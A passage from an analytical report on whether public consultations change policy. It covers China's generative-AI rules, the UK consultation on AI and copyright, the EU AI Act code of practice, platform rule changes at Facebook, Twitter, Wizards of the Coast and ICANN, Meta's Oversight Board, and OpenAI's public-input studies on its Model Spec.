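This is a single prominent reform. The government had invited the whole country to comment, so it had an unusually strong reason to appear to listen. Private lobbying could also have pushed in the same direction as the comments. The preference for people who would carry out the reform still makes sense, because they know which parts of a plan will fail, as the drone flyers did.

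### Why a one-party government asks

A government that doesn't face competitive elections can't be voted out for ignoring comments, but it still has a reason to collect them. If it restricts elections, the press and independent campaign groups, it needs other ways to find out what is going wrong, and comments are one. Balla and his co-authors think this need is greatest for provincial and city governments, which make much of China's policy, often without enough money or staff. That may be why these governments reply to comments more fully.

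Consultation can also relieve discontent by giving people an approved way to complain, and it may make the Communist Party's rule easier to accept. For this to work, the government doesn't have to change its drafts often, but people do have to believe that someone reads their comments. Balla and his co-authors note that people who expect a response and don't get one may become more discontented.

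The Wilson Center's *Evaluating the Impact of Xi's "Responsive Government" Reforms on Policy Deliberation* reports that Xi Jinping presents "responsive government" as the key to the Party's legitimacy. His reforms gather views from separate individuals, whereas earlier channels ran through communities. That could supply the same information with less risk, since people who comment alone are less likely to organise. Comment periods had given organised groups a legitimate occasion to approach policymakers. Another Wilson Center publication describes how civil society organisations use these periods to submit comments, meet officials, circulate conference reports and publicise their case online.

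Much of China's online consultation system goes unused. In *Online Consultation and the Institutionalization of Transparency and Participation in Chinese Policymaking*, Balla and Xie (2020) studied hundreds of drafts from the Ministry of Commerce and the city of Guangzhou, both leaders in online consultation. Publishing drafts had become routine but had not consistently increased public participation.

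### China's rules on generative AI

In 2023 China wrote its first binding rules on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April and took comments until 10 May. The CAC and six other government bodies published the final text on 10 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Sun and Zeng compared the two versions article by article in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The table shows the main changes that helped AI companies. Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) also lists one of these changes, the end of real-name checks.

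| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Companies must stop the model from producing it again within three months | Companies must stop it, remove it and report it |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination of the service | Suspension |
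| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Real-name checks on users | Required | Not required |
| Services used only inside a company or research institute | Unclear | Exempt |

These are substantive changes. No company could have guaranteed that a vast collection of internet text was entirely true, so the April rule on training data would have put every chatbot in breach from its first day. The July version requires only an effort that companies can make, and it adds articles that encourage innovation.

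The revisions eased companies' commercial and technical burdens but kept the political controls. Users as well as companies now have to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The rules also cover foreign services that people in China can use. Inspectors can ask for the training data and algorithms themselves, where the draft had asked only for descriptions. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people still need a security assessment.

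Lawyers who read both versions credited the comments. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), of a Chinese law firm, wrote that the regulators had substantially revised the rules because of public feedback. Sun and Zeng also think feedback mattered, and name Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among its sources. Their evidence includes the companies' public statements about the draft, so the influence may have come through the press or private meetings as easily as through the comment process. They also name research institutes affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the six bodies that joined the CAC in issuing the final rules, so part of the "public" feedback came from inside the government.

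The timetable is another reason for doubt. According to Sun and Zeng, the CAC approved the final version on 23 May, 13 days after the comment period closed. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls even the full three months unusually quick. Officials may have read every comment in those 13 days, but they probably started revising earlier, when companies were already complaining.

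The leadership's economic priorities also favored a lighter text. Two days after the final text came out, Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported that China's second-ranking leader had given strong backing to the big technology companies. The ministries that joined the CAC included those responsible for science, industry and economic planning, which had their own reasons to want a lighter text. The result matches what the companies asked for, and they very probably had some influence, but the public record doesn't show how much of the change was due to their comments, their lobbying or the government's growing friendliness to the industry.

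### The UK's preferred option

The UK's consultation on copyright and AI left a much better record. AI companies train their models on huge numbers of books, songs, pictures and articles, most of them under copyright, and UK law generally requires permission to copy them. In December 2024 the government asked whether to change the law and set out four options.

Option 0 would leave the law unchanged. Option 1 would strengthen copyright by requiring a licence in all cases. Option 2 would let AI developers copy works for training without permission. Option 3 would do the same, but let rights holders opt out and make developers disclose more about their training data. The government said it preferred option 3.

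The UK government's consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence closed on 25 February 2025 with about 11,500 responses. The government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports the preferences of the 10,112 people and organisations who answered the online survey.

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| 0. No change | 7% |
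| 3. Exception with an opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| 2. Exception without an opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

The government promised that a person would read every response without the help of AI, and about 80 officials did the work, averaging roughly 144 responses each. More than 3,000 responses were based on templates from campaigning organisations, but these don't explain the support for option 1. Even if all of them had come through the survey and backed that option, more than 80% of the remaining survey responses would still have backed it.

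The result does reflect who chose to write. Most responses came from the creative industries, while most technology companies preferred option 2 or 3. Musicians thought option 3, the compromise the government had picked, was too generous to AI companies. Some AI developers and researchers complained that it was stricter than the rules in other countries and so would not make the UK competitive.

Ministers publicly backed away from their preferred option well before they published their decision. In January 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told a House of Lords committee that starting with a preferred model had been "a mistake", according to the UK Parliament transcript. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised a "genuine reset moment", as reported in The Star's *Britain seeks 'reset' in copyright battle between AI and creators* (2026). On 18 March the government dropped option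 3 as its preference without choosing a replacement. The government wrote "We have listened" in its ministerial statement, as reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026).

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the strong views in the consultation among the reasons, along with a lack of evidence and how quickly AI and other countries' laws are changing. The government was unsure how much investment a looser law would bring to the UK, especially as developers can train their models abroad. Its impact assessment put no monetary figures on the costs and benefits of any option.

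The 88% who wanted stronger copyright have not got it. For now, the UK has in effect kept its existing law (option 0), which only 7% of those who answered the online survey chose. Most of the 88% are still much better off than they would be under option 3, because existing law already favours them.

The same consultation also asked about works that a computer generates without a human author, which UK law has protected since 1988. Most people who answered this question wanted to end the protection for works created solely by AI, and the government now proposes to do so, citing a lack of evidence that the protection is still useful. Far fewer people campaigned on this point, so the responses, or the lack of good evidence for keeping the protection, may well have had more influence.

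On training data, the government faced a lot of pressure from musicians and Parliament as well as from the consultation responses. Famous musicians campaigned against the plan while the consultation was running. A headline in IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) gives the credit to Paul McCartney and Elton John and doesn't mention the consultation. The House of Lords and the House of Commons repeatedly sent a data bill back and forth over copyright amendments, and the compromise required ministers to publish the report and the impact assessment by 18 March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*. A Lords committee then urged the government to rule out the opt-out model.

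The government has a motive to credit the consultation, since saying "we have listened" is less embarrassing than admitting that it lost to the House of Lords and musicians such as Elton John. But the consultation probably did influence the policy. By naming a preferred option, the government gave its opponents something specific to attack, and the campaign and the votes in Parliament followed. Publishing three alternatives also made it easier to retreat, because people already knew what the other options were. The influence of the 11,520 responses themselves is much harder to judge. If only a few hundred had arrived, and the musicians and the Lords had fought just as hard, ministers might well have made the same decision.

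The UK's policy on AI and copyright remains unsettled. In August 2026, in reply to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, the government promised to look at best practice on disclosing training data. In October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister to ask which department was in charge and when a promised consultation on digital copies of people's voices and faces, originally scheduled for the summer, would begin. She also noted that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Opponents have blocked the earlier plan, but neither they nor the AI companies know what will replace it.

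### The EU's code of practice

The EU, by contrast, let outsiders comment several times on one text, the code of practice for its AI Act. The act, a 2024 law, puts duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and the code explains how they can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it is obeying the law.

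Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission's AI Office organised the process. By the Commission's count, an opening consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 participants, including AI developers, academics, rights holders and campaign groups, joined the discussions that followed. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and took written comments on each. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after its deadline.

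The most contested change was to the list of risks that makers of the most powerful models must assess. The first draft named six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, only four were compulsory: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies could consider. The final code kept the four, but it also includes an instruction for companies to look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The third draft also introduced a standard form for describing a model, which should save companies work.

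Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected to the shorter list in the third draft, and the final text went partway back to what they wanted. That looks like a response to criticism, but the critics were lawmakers who could make trouble for the Commission in other ways. Companies also had other ways to influence the code. Campaign groups complained that AI developers could put their case to the experts in separate workshops. The US government pressed the Commission to drop the code, and shortly before the code came out, dozens of European companies called for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act.

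AI developers also had power that ordinary commenters lack, because a voluntary code achieves little if developers refuse to sign it. The experts had to consider what OpenAI or Google would accept, whatever other participants wrote. Most of the large American developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The successive drafts show when a provision appeared or disappeared, but not whether the experts added or removed it because of a written comment, a workshop or the fear that a company would refuse to sign.

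## Do companies and platforms change their own rules after asking the public?

Sometimes they do, but nobody knows how often, because a company may never publish the responses it received or the draft it started from. Researchers studying federal agencies, by contrast, can download thousands of dockets. The few systematic studies of companies and platforms mostly concern the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The evidence for other organisations consists of individual stories, and the famous ones are a biased sample. Reporters cover a consultation when thousands of people are angry about it, and rarely hear about a company that rewrote a clause after a few dozen emails or received no comments.

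These organisations also have much less to fear from the courts than a federal agency does. Chu (2026) explains in *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight* that a broad legal immunity gives online platforms in the United States wide discretion to remove posts and enforce their own rules. If a platform changes a rule after consulting people, it probably does so for some reason other than a duty to answer them.

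### Facebook's votes

Facebook once let its users vote on its governing documents. In early 2009 it changed its terms of use in a way that seemed to claim users' data as its own, and users protested, according to eWeek. The company wrote replacement documents and in April asked users to choose between these and the existing terms. The result would bind Facebook only if 30% of its users, then about 60 million people, voted, and about 600,000 did.

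Most voters preferred the new documents, and Facebook said it would ignore the 30% turnout threshold and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said the company would lower the threshold. But it was still 30% in 2012, when Facebook held two more votes. Facebook's announcements, in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* and Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), give that year's vote totals.

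| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 600,000 | About 60 million | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them and waived the threshold |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | More than 270 million | 87% for keeping the old documents | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | More than 300 million | 88% for keeping the old documents | Adopted the new ones |

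Facebook waived the turnout threshold when voters supported its proposal and relied on the threshold both times they opposed it. The December changes also ended the votes, as AFP reported in *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). None of the three votes made Facebook do anything it had not already proposed. The protest in early 2009 achieved more, since Facebook might not have rewritten its terms without it.

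Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice president for communications, pointed out that fewer than 1% of users had voted in December, despite emails and notices in their news feeds. That is a fair reason not to treat 589,141 voters as representative of a billion users, but Facebook could have addressed it cheaply by surveying a few thousand randomly chosen users. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the threshold and the one-week voting period were hard to meet, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*. The group also objected that the new policies would increase the risks to users' privacy. One of them let Facebook share user data with companies it owned, which by then included Instagram.

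Ordinary comments may have had a little more effect than votes. Before the June vote, Facebook took comments on its drafts and said it had used some of them in the revised versions. In the same announcement, it also listed complying with the law and responding to regulators among the reasons for the changes.

### Twitter's rule on dehumanising language

Twitter, now called X, asked for comments on a single rule. In 2018 it already banned hateful attacks on people because of their race, religion or other protected characteristics. But Canal Meio reported that a tweet saying all women should die broke the rules only if it was aimed at an individual. In September, two Twitter executives announced in *Twitter expand hate speech policy to include dehumanizing language* (Gadde and Harvey, 2018) that the company planned to extend the ban. The draft policy, which Twitter had spent three months developing,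 covered dehumanising language about people in any "identifiable group", even when a tweet named nobody.

Twitter received more than 8,000 responses from over 30 countries in two weeks. According to Twitter, people commonly asked for clearer language and examples. Many also thought that "identifiable groups" was too broad, because it would restrict what they could say about political groups and hate groups. MobileSyrup (2020) reported that others wanted Twitter to enforce its existing rules more firmly.

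Twitter's July 2019 rule covered only religious groups. It banned tweets that likened a whole religious group to vermin, for example, but not tweets that did the same to a racial group, according to KQED's *Twitter Bans 'Dehumanizing' Speech Toward Religious Groups, But Not Racial Groups (Yet)*. Twitter said it had used the feedback to make the wording clearer. In March 2020 it extended the rule to age, disability and disease. It also promised more training for staff who handle abuse reports, and said it would consult outside groups about race, ethnicity and national origin.

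The clearer wording and the training matched what respondents had asked for. It is harder to say whether the narrowing did. People who wanted to be free to insult a political party were not asking Twitter to leave out race and gender, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society criticize Twitter's speech policy for not protecting all groups* (2019) collects criticism of Twitter for doing so. Jerrel Peterson, Twitter's head of safety policy, said the company had one chance to write a policy for 350 million people speaking more than 43 languages, and had realised the policy needed to be "really small and specific". The 8,000 responses may have helped convince Twitter of that. If so, the comments influenced the policy, but in a direction many commenters would have disliked.

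Twitter was also under pressure from elsewhere. News of the policy broke in August 2018, when other platforms were banning the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and Twitter was at first refusing to. Jewish organisations had objected to a video on the site in which Louis Farrakhan, the leader of the Nation of Islam, compared Jews to termites. When the rule came out, the World Jewish Congress welcomed it in *Twitter announces updated policy banning dehumanizing hate speech* (2019) and thanked Twitter for removing the video. Complaints like these may help explain why Twitter started with religion.

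### The Dungeons & Dragons licence

Hasbro's subsidiary Wizards of the Coast publishes the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. For years, its Open Game License had let other publishers sell adventures and rulebooks based on the game. In early January 2023, a draft of a new licence leaked. It would have let Wizards collect royalties and gain creative control over other publishers' works, according to PC Gamer's *Wizards of the Coast fully retreats from D&D license changes*. TechRaptor reported that Wizards had sent the new licence privately to creators and given them a week to sign.

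Fans and publishers were furious. More than 77,000 people signed an open letter, and a campaign urged players to cancel their subscriptions to D&D Beyond, the company's online service, according to Michigan Public (2023). Some players threatened to switch to Pathfinder, a similar game from the rival publisher Paizo.

On 19 January Wizards published a softer draft and opened a survey on it. It also announced that it would release the core mechanics of the game under a Creative Commons licence, which would let anyone use them permanently, as Gordon (2023) reported. The survey was due to stay open until 3 February, but Wizards acted after a week, when more than 15,000 people had responded. In D&D Beyond's *OGL 1.0a & Creative Commons*, it published these results:

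- 88% did not want to publish under the new licence.
- 90% would have had to change some part of their business to accommodate it.
- 89% were dissatisfied with the plan to withdraw the old licence.
- 62% were satisfied with the plan to put some material under Creative Commons, and most of the rest wanted more material included.

Wizards dropped the new licence, kept the old one and released its entire reference document, the rules text that other publishers build on, under Creative Commons. This gave publishers more secure rights than they had before the leak.

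Wizards credited the survey, but it had already partly retreated before anyone filled it in. The cancelled subscriptions and threats to leave would probably have forced it to retreat further even without a survey. If the survey itself changed anything, it was most likely the Creative Commons release. Respondents asked for more material than Wizards had offered, and Wizards released more. Wizards could not easily have learned that they wanted more from a petition against the licence.

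Self-selection matters less in the Wizards survey than it did for Facebook, which could say that the 589,141 users who voted against its changes did not represent a billion others. Wizards wanted to know whether publishers would use its new licence and whether paying customers would leave, and the people angry enough to answer a survey were the most likely to leave.

### Prices for .org names

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, signs a contract with a registry for each ending, such as .com or .org. In 2019 it was renewing its contract with Public Interest Registry, also a non-profit, which ran about 10.3 million .org names. The old contract capped the registry's price increases at 10% a year. The draft of the new contract removed that cap and added a faster procedure against people who register other organisations' trademarks as web addresses.

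More than 3,200 comments arrived, and almost all objected to one of those two changes, according to Domain Incite's *After .org price outrage, ICANN says it has NOT scrapped public comments*. The Internet Commerce Association's *A Selection of Comments Submitted in Connection with the Renewal* reproduces a joint letter in which NPR, the YMCA, AARP, the National Geographic Society and others argued that millions of non-profits had invested in their .org addresses on the understanding that prices would stay capped. The Association represents domain name investors, so it had money at stake. By its count, in a letter from Muscovitch (2020), 98.1% of the comments opposed the new terms.

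ICANN signed the contract with the price cap removed. Domain Incite reported that ICANN's staff argued that .org should have the same terms as the about 1,200 other domain endings, and that competition would protect customers. The registry said it had no specific plans to raise prices. Muscovitch complained that the staff's analysis of the price cap did not mention the opponents' views. If so, ICANN did not give even a procedural response. When a registrar challenged the decision, ICANN's board replied that its values did not require it to "accede to each request or demand made in public comments", according to Domain Incite's *Four big developments in the .org pricing scandal*.

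Competition may well protect someone who is choosing a new web address, but it does little for a charity that has had the same one for 20 years. Changing it would mean reprinting leaflets, losing links from other sites and hoping that donors found the new one. The commenters who objected most strongly were therefore the least able to leave.

Unlike most private bodies, ICANN has an independent review process similar to a court. Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, used it in February 2020 to challenge ICANN's decision to remove price caps. Almost three years later, the review panel found that ICANN had removed the caps improperly and broken its own bylaws, according to CircleID (2023). But the ruling did not by itself restore the caps. BTW Media describes the public's submissions as inputs to ICANN's decision, not votes that could approve or amend a contract between two other parties.

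Domain Incite wrote that comments had never had a meaningful effect on whether ICANN approved a renewal like that of the .org contract. In 2024 ICANN received comments on the next .com contract from 28 people and organisations. In a draft resolution approving the contract, ICANN (2024) wrote that it had considered all the comments "even if they did not lead to changes".

### Who comments to Meta's Oversight Board?

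Facebook (now Meta) announced the Oversight Board in 2018, when public trust in the company was very low, and the Board began work in 2020. Its members, who include academics, journalists and human rights experts, choose cases from people's appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts, and from cases Meta refers to them. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding. It also recommends changes to Meta's general rules, which Meta can refuse but has promised to answer publicly within 60 days. Meta has no legal duty to answer, but according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, it has kept its promise.

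When the Oversight Board takes a case, it publishes a description and usually allows about two weeks for comments. A panel of five members reads the comments along with Meta's answers to its questions, and the full Board reviews the panel's draft decision. Commenters who want to change Meta's rules therefore have to persuade the Board, which then has to persuade Meta.

The Oversight Board asks for specific information. In a case about Community Notes, a system in which volunteers add context to misleading posts, it asked for research on how well such systems work in different political climates and which features of a country might affect them. The Board received 3,250 comments in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026).

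Silva (2025), in *Comportamento Judicial e o Facebook Oversight Board*, studied 118 of the Oversight Board's decisions up to April 2025. Only 65 drew any public comments, and more than half of those drew between 6 and 20. The case about Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump drew 9,666. One about the slogan "From the River to the Sea" drew 2,412, about three quarters of the Board's total for 2024. The public commented on 20 decisions concerning Europe and 17 concerning North America, but only 7 concerning South America. Chala, in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, found that the Board's decisions cover many countries but concentrate in a few.

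### Do the Board's decisions follow the comments?

Silva used the language model GPT-4 to judge whether each commenter wanted a post kept up or removed. Twenty-two decisions had enough clear positions to compare with the ruling, and the Board sided with the majority of commenters in 14 (64%).

That is hardly better than chance, because the Board usually kept posts up whatever commenters wanted. Silva's percentages imply that it kept the post up in 12 of the 15 cases where most commenters wanted it kept, and in 5 of the 7 where most wanted it removed. If the Board had ignored the comments and kept up the same proportion of posts, it would have agreed with the majority about 60% of the time. With so few cases, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

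The comparison also misses much of what the comments are for. The Board asks commenters for information about language, culture and politics, not for a vote on each post. Someone who explains what a phrase means in a particular dialect may influence the reasoning without changing the result. Among Board decisions that drew comments, 59% of those concerning North America mentioned a particular comment, compared with 45% for Europe and 29% for South America.

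*Platforming the People's Perspectives* (Lee, 2023), a Stanford thesis, found no link between the number of comments and the effectiveness of the Board's recommendations. But in interviews, people inside and outside the Board told Lee that comments made its decisions better informed and more legitimate. Board members and staff have some reason to say so, since they run the process. Still, the interviews and the statistics are compatible, because one well-informed comment could help a great deal and its effect would not show up in a count of comments.

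### How many recommendations does Meta carry out?

According to the Board's 2024 report, Meta has implemented, is working on or says it already follows 74% of the Board's recommendations. The Board's August 2025 breakdown is less favorable.

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 |
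| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this, or already did it, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta left it out of its reply or reframed it | 26 |

Published evidence shows that Meta fully carried out 60 of the 315 recommendations (19%), or 34% including those it partially carried out. In its five-year report, the Oversight Board simply wrote that Meta had "implemented 75%" of the recommendations, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* repeated the claim. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, which can include refusing them, by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

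In its list for the second half of 2025, Meta marks some of the Board's requests as complete even though it labels them implemented "in part" and does not plan to do more on them. One asked Meta to publish the number of accounts it restricts, with the reasons, broken down by region and country. Meta now does this for EU member states, in reports it publishes under the EU's Digital Services Act. Another concerned CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track popular posts and that Meta has replaced. The Board wanted a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could carry on their work with the replacement. Meta described improvements to the new tool but reported no survey.

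The Board has needed tools like CrowdTangle to check Meta's claims. After a case about an Iranian protest slogan, Meta said it had carried out a recommendation but gave no evidence, according to Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board*. The Board's staff used CrowdTangle to look for the effect themselves.

Some of the changes are substantial. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous people. It ended this blanket ban on the Board's recommendation, and the Board then measured a 19.5% rise in the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word. Meta also began labelling AI-generated content in 2024, after the Board reviewed an altered video of Joe Biden in a case that drew only 49 public comments. Users who break certain rules for the first time can now avoid a penalty by completing a short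 lesson. These changes are good evidence that the Board influences Meta, but they don't show that public comments influence the Board's decisions.

Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits the Board with meaningful reforms and real independence from Meta, but argues that nobody has a meaningful way to measure its impact. The 74% figure, for example, counts a small change to a notification and the end of a worldwide speech ban as one recommendation each.

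### Big decisions without the Board

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with Community Notes. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, for instance by letting users call gay people mentally ill. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Meta's Oversight Board later wrote that the company had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'*. In April the Board made 17 recommendations about the overhaul, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

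That November, Meta asked the Board only for advice on how to decide which countries to leave out when it expanded Community Notes abroad. In its call for comments, the Board also invited research on fact-checking and other responses to misleading posts. In March 2026 the Board publicly criticised the expansion, according to CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026). Like many federal agencies, Meta had asked for comments after making its main decision, although it had not yet decided everything about other countries.

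The Board has since taken on larger subjects. After a call for comments in January 2026, it reviewed for the first time Meta's practice of disabling whole accounts. In June it said that the process raised "serious questions" about fairness, MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported. In September it ruled that deepfakes targeting a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner had to be removed from Facebook. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also made nine recommendations.

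The Board can order Meta to remove a post within weeks or months, but it can wait years for a change in general practice. After Brazil's 2022 election, it asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election protections worked. In October the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta still had not done so and kept citing totals such as the number of accounts removed. The Board also depends on Meta for money, and in May the company agreed to fund it through 2028 (Reuters, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, 2026).

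### Can customers do the work of courts?

A company that nobody can sue may still fear losing customers or looking bad. The four consultations outside the Board fit that idea fairly well.

| Consultation | Response | Outcome | Could objectors leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, December 2012 | 88% of 668,872 voters against | Adopted anyway | With difficulty, since their friends were there |
| Twitter, 2018–19 | More than 8,000 responses, with mixed requests | Clearer but much narrower rule | Yes, but leaving would not stop the abuse |
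| Dungeons & Dragons, 2023 | 88% of 15,000 would not use the licence | Withdrawn | Yes, to a rival game |
| .org prices, 2019 | About 98% of more than 3,200 against | Cap removed anyway | Only by giving up their address |

How easily people could leave explains the outcomes better than the size of the majority, since Facebook and ICANN faced objections about as lopsided as Wizards did. Pressure from people who could easily leave also worked much faster than a tribunal. Wizards gave up within four weeks of the leak, while Namecheap needed nearly three years to win a ruling that did not restore the caps.

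But four famous cases can't establish a pattern, and Wizards may have had other reasons to retreat. Publishers had built businesses on the old licence and might have sued if the company had tried to withdraw it. Managers may also have already accepted the retreat and used the survey mostly as a respectable way to announce it. Customers can cancel their subscriptions without a consultation, but a consultation can add detail about which terms are driving them away.

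Embarrassment pressures a company less reliably than lost sales do, because the company can choose whose disapproval to care about. Zuckerberg's January 2025 overhaul of Meta's moderation rules responded to complaints about censorship, although it was bound to anger people who wanted stricter moderation. Criticism from one side may even reassure the other. ICANN also got months of bad publicity over .org and did not back down.

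The threat of users leaving also cannot explain why Meta accepts as many of the Board's recommendations as it does, since few people would close their accounts over the wording of a notification. Meta may accept these changes because they are easy to make, because its own staff already wanted them, or because it has promised to answer publicly and would find a refusal awkward to justify. Federal agencies face similar pressure to justify refusals, although in Meta's case no judge enforces it. This pressure seems to work better on details than on decisions that matter a great deal to the company, such as how it checks facts.

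Pressure from customers also differs from pressure from courts. A US court can make an agency answer a good objection from one person with no money, but a company worried about sales has reason to listen to customers in proportion to what they spend. Many of the people most affected by a platform's rules are not really its customers. The Scottish councillor, for example, could not have removed the deepfake by closing her Facebook account in protest.

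## Have public calls changed AI companies' rules for model behaviour?

Public calls have changed AI companies' rules for model behaviour, at least a little. The clearest changes came from people a company recruited and questioned. Companies also say that open calls for comment led to many changes, but they rarely identify those changes.

Like the platforms, AI companies can usually decide whether to ask the public about their rules. Some publish documents describing how their models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Both companies try to train their models to follow these documents, so a change in the text can affect what a chatbot tells millions of people.

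### Three ways of asking

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot should write political adverts tailored to individual voters.

An AI company could publish an *open call*, which anyone may answer, usually through an online form. Campaigners and keen users would probably send most of the answers. They might point out a problem the company had missed, but their answers wouldn't show how common their opinions are.

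The company could question a *recruited panel*, a group that it chooses and usually pays. A well-chosen panel resembles the population better than the people who answer an open call do. But its members answer the company's questions, often quickly and alone, and have little chance to suggest different ones.

It could also hold a *deliberative forum*, recruiting members in much the same way but giving them briefing material and letting them discuss the question with each other and with experts. Someone who likes the idea of tailored adverts may reconsider after hearing how cheaply a campaign could produce a million of them. A forum therefore gives a better picture of people's considered opinions, but it costs more, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the result.

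### OpenAI's first two versions

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and invited the public to comment through an online form. The document listed broad objectives, such as helping users and benefiting humanity, followed by rules and then defaults that users or developers could change. OpenAI admitted some doubts in the text. For example, it expected people to argue about its default that the model should be objective, and it was unhappy with how little its models explained when refusing requests.

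The first Model Spec was closer to an American interim final rule than to a proposed rule, because OpenAI published it as a description of how it already wanted its models to behave and took comments afterwards. There is no public docket of the comments, so outsiders cannot check how many people wrote in or what they wanted.

OpenAI published the first major revision of its Model Spec in February 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it credited feedback on the first version, along with its own research and experience of running the models. It also described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI said these studies had "directly informed some modifications", but accepted that they did not yet reflect broad opinion.

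In the announcement, OpenAI came close to naming a change that people had asked for. It wrote that models should understand a user's goals, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback when appropriate, and called these "requests we've heard and improved on". It didn't say who or how many people had made the requests, or which sentences it had changed as a result.

OpenAI also released the text for anyone to reuse and promised to publish new versions in a public repository. Outsiders can therefore compare successive versions, much as researchers compare a proposed rule with a final rule, but they don't have the comments made in between.

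The new version was also long, and Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, worried that few people would have time to read it closely.

### The August 2025 study

OpenAI's next exercise avoided that problem because participants did not have to read the Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) is the most detailed account the company has published of how public input changed its rules.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers, explained their rankings, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added criteria of their own. One answer came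 from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the company had generated the other three to cover a range of realistic opinions.

OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, and told it to rank the same answers according to the text. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

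OpenAI probably measured the 80% agreement by comparing pairs of answers, since it refers to pairwise preferences elsewhere in its account. Four answers make six pairs. If the ranker prefers A, then B, then C, then D, and a participant prefers A, C, B, D, they disagree only about B and C, so they agree on five of the six pairs (83%). Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average. If OpenAI did measure agreement this way, the typical participant disagreed with the ranker on roughly one pair per prompt.

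That is a lot of agreement, particularly on prompts that OpenAI chose because they were contentious, but the Spec may account for less of it than it seems to. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranker on human preference data, which probably affected how the model interpreted the text. A model with that training might agree with people fairly often even without the Spec. To check, OpenAI could have the same model rank the answers without it. If agreement were still around 75%, the study would mostly have shown that the model has learned what people like. It would also help to know how often the participants agreed with each other, since no single set of rules could satisfy people who want opposite things.

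### From rankings to new rules

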